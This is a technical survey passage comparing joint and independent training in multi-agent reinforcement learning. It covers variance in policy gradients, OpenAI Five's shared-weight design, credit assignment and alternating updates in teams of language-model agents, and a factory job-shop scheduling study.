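In *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, Yang and Liu (2026) measured the variance of the standard gradient estimate in a one-step game where N agents share N resources. The variance rose from 8.9 with five agents to about 5,700 with 1,500.

They then trained agents to assign computing jobs to servers, using the same core settings for each method. With two agents, IPPO, MAPPO and their own method, DG-PG, performed similarly. The table gives the rewards for larger teams. Rewards closer to zero are better.

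| Agents | IPPO | MAPPO | DG-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −23.04 | −21.63 | −10.97 |
| 10 | −28.71 | −29.40 | −9.69 |

Yang and Liu trained IPPO and MAPPO for 2.5 times as many episodes as DG-PG, and report that neither converged at their largest scales. MAPPO's central critic did not help much, probably because agents receive the same noisy team reward as in IPPO.

DG-PG uses an engineering model of the system, such as a formula for balanced server loads, to set a target, and gives each agent a signal based on whether its action moved the system towards that target. The variance of this signal levelled off at about 2 from 100 agents upwards. DG-PG trained 1,500 agents in about 35 minutes on a laptop, and from 200 agents upwards it slightly outperformed a central heuristic that used information from every server. IPPO and MAPPO had no such model, so comparing them with DG-PG measures the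 value of engineering knowledge as well as the harm from noise.

Teams of language models show a similar effect on a smaller scale. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares a shared reward with an estimate of what the team would lose without a given agent. For one role, the estimate had 41% as much noise as the shared reward with three agents, 15% with six and 9% with nine. In teams of nine, agents trained with a difference reward beat those trained with the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. With three agents, another low-noise signal did not improve training, perhaps because the shared reward was only about 1.4 times as noisy as that signal.

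Larger teams may also need smaller policy updates, since the combined change in all the agents' policies grows with the team.

### Training time and memory

Independent training is not always faster. *Harnessing Implicit Cooperation* (2026) measured training time in a simulated local energy market with 2 and 34 agents.

| Algorithm | Training | 2 agents | 34 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Independent | 125 min | 460 min |
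| APPO, an asynchronous PPO | Independent | 52 min | 149 min |
| Soft actor-critic | Centralised | 7 min | 23 min |

Every method took about three to four times as long with seventeen times as many agents. The centralised method was the fastest, but much of the difference is probably due to its algorithm, soft actor-critic, which reuses old experience, while the PPO methods mostly do not.

Independent processes can also use more memory in total. *Distributed Influence-Augmented Local Simulators for Parallel MARL in Large Networked Systems* (2022) replaced one simulator of a whole warehouse with a separate local simulator for each agent. With 100 agents, each local simulator used about 208 megabytes, compared with 607 for the shared one, but the local simulators together used 20,750.

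The largest savings came from sharing one policy among many similar agents. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026) trained one policy for each of two building types in a total of 26.7 minutes and used both for groups of 7 to 1,000 buildings. Only the time needed to run the policies grew, in proportion to the number of buildings. This works because each building's state depends on its own actions, and the buildings coordinate through one shared number.

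The same study puts the usual limit for centralised training at a few dozen agents. Newer joint methods go well past that. *Sable* (Mahjoub, Abramowitz and colleagues, 2025) trained one sequence model for the whole team and scaled it to more than a thousand agents, with memory use growing linearly. The earlier version of the paper, *Sable* (2024), reports that the model ranked first on 34 of 45 cooperative tasks and, in tests with up to 512 agents, processed up to 6.5 times as many steps per second as the Multi-Agent Transformer, an older sequence model. But a model of this kind needs the whole team's observations when the agents act, not just during training.

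### Where independent learners overtake joint methods

Independent learners have their clearest advantage over methods whose tables or networks must represent every combination of the agents' actions. *Learning to crawl* (2025) shows this in a simulated crawling robot with many suckers. Separate learners needed one table of eight entries per sucker, while a central controller's table grew exponentially with the number of suckers it handled. The central controller crawled faster but took much longer to train. Several controllers, each handling a group of suckers, performed almost as well as the central controller and could be trained on much longer robots.

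*Network Distributed Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Consensus Control of Quadcopters* (2026) found a smaller gap. Three agents took 3.7 seconds to agree on a common state with the distributed controller and 3.6 with the central one. For N agents, the central controller needs N² + N inputs and 2N outputs, which is 12 and 6 for three agents but 10,100 and 200 for a hundred. The distributed controller, trained with three agents, worked in larger groups without retraining, but these groups took longer to agree because each agent communicated with only two neighbours.

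In StarCraft, independent learners showed no such advantage over MAPPO, whose critic grows only moderately with the number of agents. IPPO fell behind MAPPO in the battle with 27 agents and in the larger SMACv2 scenarios, probably because agents in big teams miss more of what is happening. Independent learning should therefore gain most from scale when each agent's results depend mainly on its own actions and those of a few neighbours. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* adds that independent learning often works well when agents are alike, share parameters and receive frequent rewards, but coordinates poorly in tightly coupled tasks.

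### The price of diversity

Diversity within a team also requires more memory and computation. A hundred separate networks have a hundred times as many weights as one shared network. *HyperMARL* (2024) tested a compromise in which a second network generates each agent's weights. Its speed and memory use fell between those of one shared network and fully separate ones. The tests covered only running the policies, but separate networks also take more computation to update.

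Measuring diversity also takes more computation as the number of agents grows. System Neural Diversity (SND) compares every pair of agents, which requires 45 comparisons for ten agents, 4,950 for 100 and 124,750 for 500. Ray timed one full measurement for 500 agents at 15.5 seconds. Measuring once in each of 500 training rounds would add more than two hours.

Ray's alternative, Graph-SND, averages the distances over a sample of pairs. Sampling a random tenth of the pairs cut the time for 500 agents to 1.6 seconds. The number of sampled pairs still grows with the square of the team's size, so Ray also tested random networks that link each agent to the same small number of others. With nine links per agent, 500 agents needed 2,250 comparisons, and the result stayed within 0.13 per cent of the value computed from all pairs.

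The sampled measure also worked for controlling diversity. In nine matched pairs of training runs with 50 agents, Diversity Control (DiCo) with a tenth of the agent pairs kept SND within 1 per cent of its target on average. Rewards did not differ detectably from those of runs that used every agent pair, although nine pairs of runs could be too few to detect a small difference. If the set of links is fixed, the score can be zero even when agents that are not linked behave differently.

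Training a diverse population multiplies the computation needed for training. If each member gets as much experience as a single self-play agent, 16 members need 16 times as much. In the Capture the Flag experiments of McKee and colleagues, the last eight of 16 members added little strength. Methods that compare members through play also need more matches. With BRDiv, a pool of ten partners needs 20 policies and 100 pairings. Systems such as *MALib* (2021) train populations in parallel, which shortens training time but leaves the total computation much the same.

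## Joint and separate training in large and applied systems

Researchers can train small benchmark agents in many ways and compare the results. Teams that build large systems usually finish only one or two full training runs, because each takes months or a great deal of computation. A strong result from such a system shows that its design can work, but only a controlled comparison shows which parts were necessary.

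### OpenAI Five

In the video game Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy each other's base. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a game lasts about 45 minutes. In April 2019, OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, beat the reigning world champions 2–0. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it also won 99.4 per cent of 7,257 games against the public, counting as wins the games that human players abandoned.

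OpenAI Five controlled each of its five heroes with a copy of the same recurrent network, which had about 159 million weights. PPO updated those weights with the experience of all five heroes, so the heroes were not independent learners, although OpenAI's original announcement described a separate network for each one.

| Part of the system | Separate or shared? |
|---|---|
| Memory of the game so far | Separate for each hero |
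| Choice of action | Separate for each hero |
| Network weights | Shared by all five |
| Observations | Nearly identical, because Dota 2 shows each player what the whole team can see |
| Processing during play | Each copy could use part of what the other copies had computed from their observations |
| Critic | A second output of the policy network, with the same inputs |
| Reward | Each hero's own at first, later the team's average |

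OpenAI Five is therefore closest to IPPO with parameter sharing. A critic that read all five heroes' observations would have gained almost no extra information, much as IPPO and MAPPO become the same algorithm in the Google football tasks. Giving the critic hidden information about the opponents could have helped. AlphaStar's critic had that information during training, and Berner and colleagues considered it a promising addition for Dota 2. However, OpenAI Five's agents were less independent than a MAPPO team in that they exchanged information while playing.

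The reward moved gradually from individual to shared. If hero i earns a reward ρ_i and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

$$r_i = (1-\tau)\rho_i + \tau\bar\rho$$

where τ is a weight that OpenAI called team spirit. Suppose one hero earns 1 and the other four earn nothing. With τ at 0, that hero keeps the whole reward. At 0.5 it receives 0.6 and each team-mate 0.1, and at 1 all five receive 0.2. Low values spare each hero the noise from its team-mates' actions while it learns basic skills.

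Berner and colleagues tested different weights in small training runs of about a week. They rated skill on a scale where random play scores 0 and the version that beat the world champions scores 254. Agents with a weight of 0 learned fastest up to a rating of about 125, but by 150 a weight of 0.5 was best. The researchers expected a weight of 1 to be best later and eventually used it in the main run, but the small runs ended too early to test that expectation.

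At one stage, all five heroes tended to move together along one of the map's three main paths, which won fights but gave up the resources on the other two. The two-a-side football teams with a diversity target of 0 similarly chased the ball together. OpenAI responded by assigning heroes to random paths during training and penalising them for leaving. Removing this rule in a later small test made little difference.

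The agents played 80 per cent of their training games against the latest version of themselves and 20 per cent against older versions, a much simpler arrangement than the AlphaStar league. OpenAI reports that the agents could also play on teams with people, although they had trained only with copies of themselves, and that testers felt supported by them. These impressions don't measure how much worse the agents played with unfamiliar teammates.

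OpenAI repeated the full-scale training once, using the final design from the start. The run took two months, and the resulting system won more than 98 per cent of its games against the original. This is good evidence that the design works reliably, but the repeat kept the shared weights, the critic and the exchange of information between heroes. Berner and colleagues acknowledge that full experiments on every design choice were impractical. OpenAI Five therefore shows that PPO with shared weights and no central critic can reach champion level, but not how well five separate networks would have performed.

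### What "joint" means for language models

Controlled comparisons are more common for teams of language models, which cost less to train than OpenAI Five. In a typical team, a main agent divides up a task and subagents carry out the parts, for instance by searching the web. Many of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with one another instead of using a critic:

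$$A_k = \frac{R_k - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R)}$$

R_k is the reward of answer k, and the mean and standard deviation cover the whole group. The update then clips large policy changes, as PPO does.

In this field, "joint training" usually means that agents learn at the same time while working together, and "separate training" means that each learns without the others. Many jointly trained teams would count as independent learners in the older literature. For example, in *Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025), Hong, Yin and colleagues trained a planner and a tool-using subagent as two models on two servers. Each model learned from its own actions, and the servers exchanged little more than rewards.

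The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes training only the main agent as the most common approach and the one that needs the fewest resources. It avoids the instability of training several agents together, but the subagents cannot improve. Training all the agents with a shared baseline needs extra normalisation to stay stable, and giving each role its own advantage estimates and data takes the most engineering.

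### Agents trained apart and then combined

The largest reported benefit of joint training comes from *Stronger-MAS* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2025). In its Plan-Path task, two agents must find a route through a 10 × 10 grid. One computes a route with software tools, and the other checks the result and gives the final moves. Both start as the same small language model, with 1.7 billion parameters.

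| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| One untrained model working alone | 5% |
| Tool agent trained alone, tested alone | 11% |
| Other agent trained alone, tested alone | 14.5% |
| Both trained alone, then combined | 16% |
| Both trained together | 96% |
| Both trained together, then given each other's role | 6% |

An untrained pair already solved 10 per cent of the problems, so training the agents separately added only about 6 points to the team's score. The sharp drop after the swap shows that the agents trained together had specialised.

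The separate-training control is weak, however, because an agent that trained alone had to solve the whole problem and so never practised handing over a result or checking one. Training each agent in its own role beside a fixed partner would separate the benefit of learning the role from that of two agents adapting to each other.

With a larger, 8-billion-parameter model, joint training with ordinary GRPO lowered the team's score on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, from 17.6 to 10.3 per cent. GRPO assumes that all the answers in a group respond to the same prompt, but in a conversation each agent's later prompts contain whatever its partner wrote earlier. Zhao, Hu and colleagues changed the method to sample four alternatives from the same point in the conversation at every turn, compare them and continue with the best. With this change, the team scored 18.1 per cent. Because the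 alternatives start from the same point, differences in reward reflect the agent's own choice. COMA does something similar by holding the other agents' actions fixed.

The same study compared one shared model with a separate model for each role. Among the small models, the separate ones scored 24.0 per cent on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, and the shared one scored 20.9. On the mathematics benchmark OlympiadBench, the shared model scored higher, with 39.6 per cent against 35.2. Zhao, Hu and colleagues suggest that writing and testing code are distinct skills, while the two mathematical roles involve similar reasoning and so benefit from pooled experience. The larger models scored almost the same either way on OlympiadBench, at 56.8 and 56.6 per cent.

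*CoCoA* (2025) also found that separate training hurt performance, although it used supervised and preference training instead of reinforcement learning. Three models, each trained on one segment of a question-answering task, did worse than one model trained on all three segments. That model also did worse than one trained to produce the whole chain of reasoning.

Individual training can still help a team a little. In *Compositional RL* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model works with three larger, frozen models. Under one method of combining their answers, training the smaller model alone with GRPO raised the team's average score over eight benchmarks from 0.572 to 0.587. The larger models may have left it little room to contribute more.

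Some controls described as tests of joint training measure something else. *Reducing Cognitive Overhead in Tool Use via Multi-Small-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) replaced both trained agents with untrained ones, and the score fell by 3.6. This shows that training helped, but not whether the agents had to train together.

### Credit for subagents

Sharing a reward can do harm when the quality of a subagent's work doesn't match the team's result. A research team may reach the right answer despite a misleading report from one subagent, or fail despite a useful one. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Delegation to Coordination* on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard factual questions that require web searches, using one model, Ling-3-Flash, for the main agent and all the subagents.

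LEAD-RL starts with the team's GRPO advantage. A second language model, which is given the correct answer, labels each subagent's report helpful, neutral or harmful. Subagents with helpful reports keep the advantage only if it is positive, and those with harmful reports keep it only if it is negative. Subagents with neutral reports always keep it.

If the team tries a question four times and succeeds once, the successful attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. Under shared credit, a subagent that found a key fact in a failed attempt would learn to avoid what it did. LEAD-RL sets that subagent's advantage to 0. A subagent that misled the team in the successful attempt also gets 0 instead of +1.73.

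All three reinforcement learning variants started from the same model and used the same data. The step counts in the table cover only the longest chain of work, so when several subagents work in parallel, only the slowest one's steps are included.

| Training | Accuracy | Helpful reports | Harmful reports | Steps per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 72.50% | 27.1% | 12.9% | 403 |
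| Main agent only | 70.39% | 27.4% | 11.2% | 422 |
| All agents, shared credit | 71.00% | 21.2% | 13.8% | 323 |
| All agents, adjusted credit (LEAD-RL) | 73.49% | 31.5% | 9.9% | 244 |

Training only the main agent and training all the agents on shared credit both reduced the team's accuracy. LEAD-RL beat shared credit by 2.49 points and shortened the longest chain of work by 24.5 per cent. Shared credit made helpful reports rarer and harmful ones slightly more common, as one would expect if it rewarded and punished the wrong subagents. The higher share of helpful reports under LEAD-RL is weaker evidence, because its training used the same labelling rules.

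LEAD-RL raised accuracy by only about 1 point from its starting level. Earlier supervised training on examples had raised it far more, from the original model's 58.0 per cent in the same set-up. LEAD-RL ran for 60 updates, compared with 35 for main-agent training and 34 for shared credit, and the researchers report no repeat runs. The saving in steps is therefore a firmer result than the gain in accuracy.

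Freezing the subagents was also awkward in this experiment because all the roles used one network. Wu, Liu and colleagues point out that if the updated network later plays the subagents, the subagents' behaviour changes without any training for that role. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by using separate models. On three benchmarks of research tasks, training both models beat training the planner beside a frozen subagent, and also beat training a single agent. The subagent's reward combined the team's success with a language model's rating of the subagent's own work, so this is another case where joint training did well with individual credit. The result doesn't show that training everyone on the team reward alone would have worked.

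### Updating together or taking turns

Two agents can also take turns learning, with one held fixed while the other trains. This makes the learner's environment stationary during its turn, but its partner may later change in ways that make what it learned useless. Wu, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *JoMoHa*, found a severe example in ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks.

One model in their system, the Engineer, writes a harness, which is a program that guides a second model and tracks its progress. The second model, the Solver, carries out the task. When the researchers trained the two in long alternating phases, the success rate rose from 83.0 to 90.5 per cent after the first stage and then fell to 78.5, 48.5 and 31.5.

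To find the cause, they tested an earlier and a later Solver with the same harness and with none.

| Solver | No harness | Same fixed harness |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 82.5% | 78.5% |
| Later | 48.0% | 31.0% |

With the harness, the success rate fell by 47.5 points. The Solver's own decline accounts for 34.5 of these points, and the other 13 came from the harness becoming more harmful to it. In one task, the Solver had to clean a sponge and put it on a cart. The later Solver did this in 14 turns without the harness. With the old harness, it ran out of turns because a programming error kept the harness from recording that the sponge was clean, so the harness kept sending the Solver back to clean it. The earlier Solver had succeeded despite the same error.

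Plain simultaneous training avoided the collapse but brought no clear benefit either:

| What the researchers trained | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Engineer only | 80.5% |
| Solver only, without a harness | 89.5% |
| Solver, beside an Engineer that never changed | 90.5% |
| Both at once, without coordination | 88.5% |
| Both at once, with four coordination measures | 97.0% |

In the version without coordination, each model had its own critic and learned from its own output and a shared task reward, so the two were close to independent learners. The first added measure gave each critic information about the conditions the pair was working under. The second scaled the two roles' returns separately, and the third gave more weight to experience in which the partner's behaviour matched its current behaviour. The fourth gave the Solver three updates for every two of the Engineer's. Each measure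 alone raised the result to between 91.5 and 92.5 per cent.

This is one of the clearest cases in which extra joint information and coordination helped language-model agents. The small differences between scores are less reliable. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which fits a test of 200 tasks, so the gap between 88.5 and 89.5 would be two tasks. The 8.5-point gain from combining the four measures would be about 17 tasks, but the researchers don't report how much scores varied between training runs.

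Other systems alternate updates between components or weight them unequally. *Memory Intelligence Agent* (2026) trains an executor while a planner stays frozen, and then does the reverse. *DUET* (2026) updates a solver and its grader in alternate rounds, because changing both at once would make it hard to tell which change had helped. *rSIM* (2025) found that updating a planner and a reasoner equally and simultaneously led to conflicting changes and made it hard to assign credit. It still trains both, but with a weight of 0.7 on the planner in the first stage and 0.3 in the second.

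These choices conflict less than they seem to. The alternating run in ALFWorld performed best after its first stage, so a method that stops after one exchange could miss a later collapse. Frequent, small turns also give each partner less time to become outdated. The benefit of joint training varies more between studies, probably in part because agents differ in how well they can succeed alone. The Solver completed 89.5 per cent of the ALFWorld tasks without a harness, while neither agent trained alone for Plan-Path solved more than 14.5 per cent of its problems.

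### Scheduling a factory

A factory scheduling study has a better control for separate training. *An Analysis of the Coordination Gap between Joint and Modular Learning* (Link, Hoss and Klarmann, 2026) simulates a job shop, where each job must visit several machines in a fixed order and automatic vehicles carry it between them. One agent chooses the next operation and another chooses the vehicle, and both try to finish the last job as early as possible.

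In joint training, the two agents learned together with MAPPO, using one critic and a shared reward. In modular training, each agent learned with a fixed rule in the other's place, such as always sending the vehicle that could reach the job soonest. Four vehicle rules and ten job rules gave 40 possible pairs of separately trained agents. Every agent therefore practised its role with a working partner, unlike the separately trained agents in Plan-Path.

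Joint training produced schedules about 3 per cent shorter than those from the best modular pair, a difference Link and colleagues call the coordination gap. The gap reached 3.6 per cent when the number of vehicles per job was balanced and shrank to 0.5 per cent when there were very few or very many.

The researchers then also varied processing and transport times. The table gives the average gap in each case, with cases split at 0.5 vehicles per job.

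| | Few vehicles | Many vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| **Processing takes longer than transport** | 3.8% | 1.1% |
| **Transport takes longer than processing** | 0.8% | 3.0% |

Coordination mattered most when neither the vehicles nor the machines were a bottleneck. With few vehicles and slow transport, the vehicles become the bottleneck and the order of operations makes little difference. In several such settings joint training gained nothing, and in one it was slightly worse. With many vehicles and slow processing, the machines become the bottleneck instead. The largest gap between joint and separate training in any setting was 6.7 per cent. A regression on measures of the balance between transport and processing explained 64 per cent of the variation in this gap across 126 settings.

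The best simple pair of scheduling rules beat every learned scheduler, including the jointly trained one. The learned schedulers all beat the rules only after the researchers removed the three strongest of the 40 rule pairs from the comparison. The study is therefore better evidence about how to train two learners than about whether a factory should use learned schedulers. Its confidence intervals cover variation between test problems, not between training runs.

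Modular training has practical advantages that schedule length does not measure. A factory may buy its vehicles and machine controls from different suppliers, who are unlikely to train their systems together. Replacing one part of a jointly trained system may also mean retraining the rest. Link and colleagues consider modular training a viable alternative when one task dominates.
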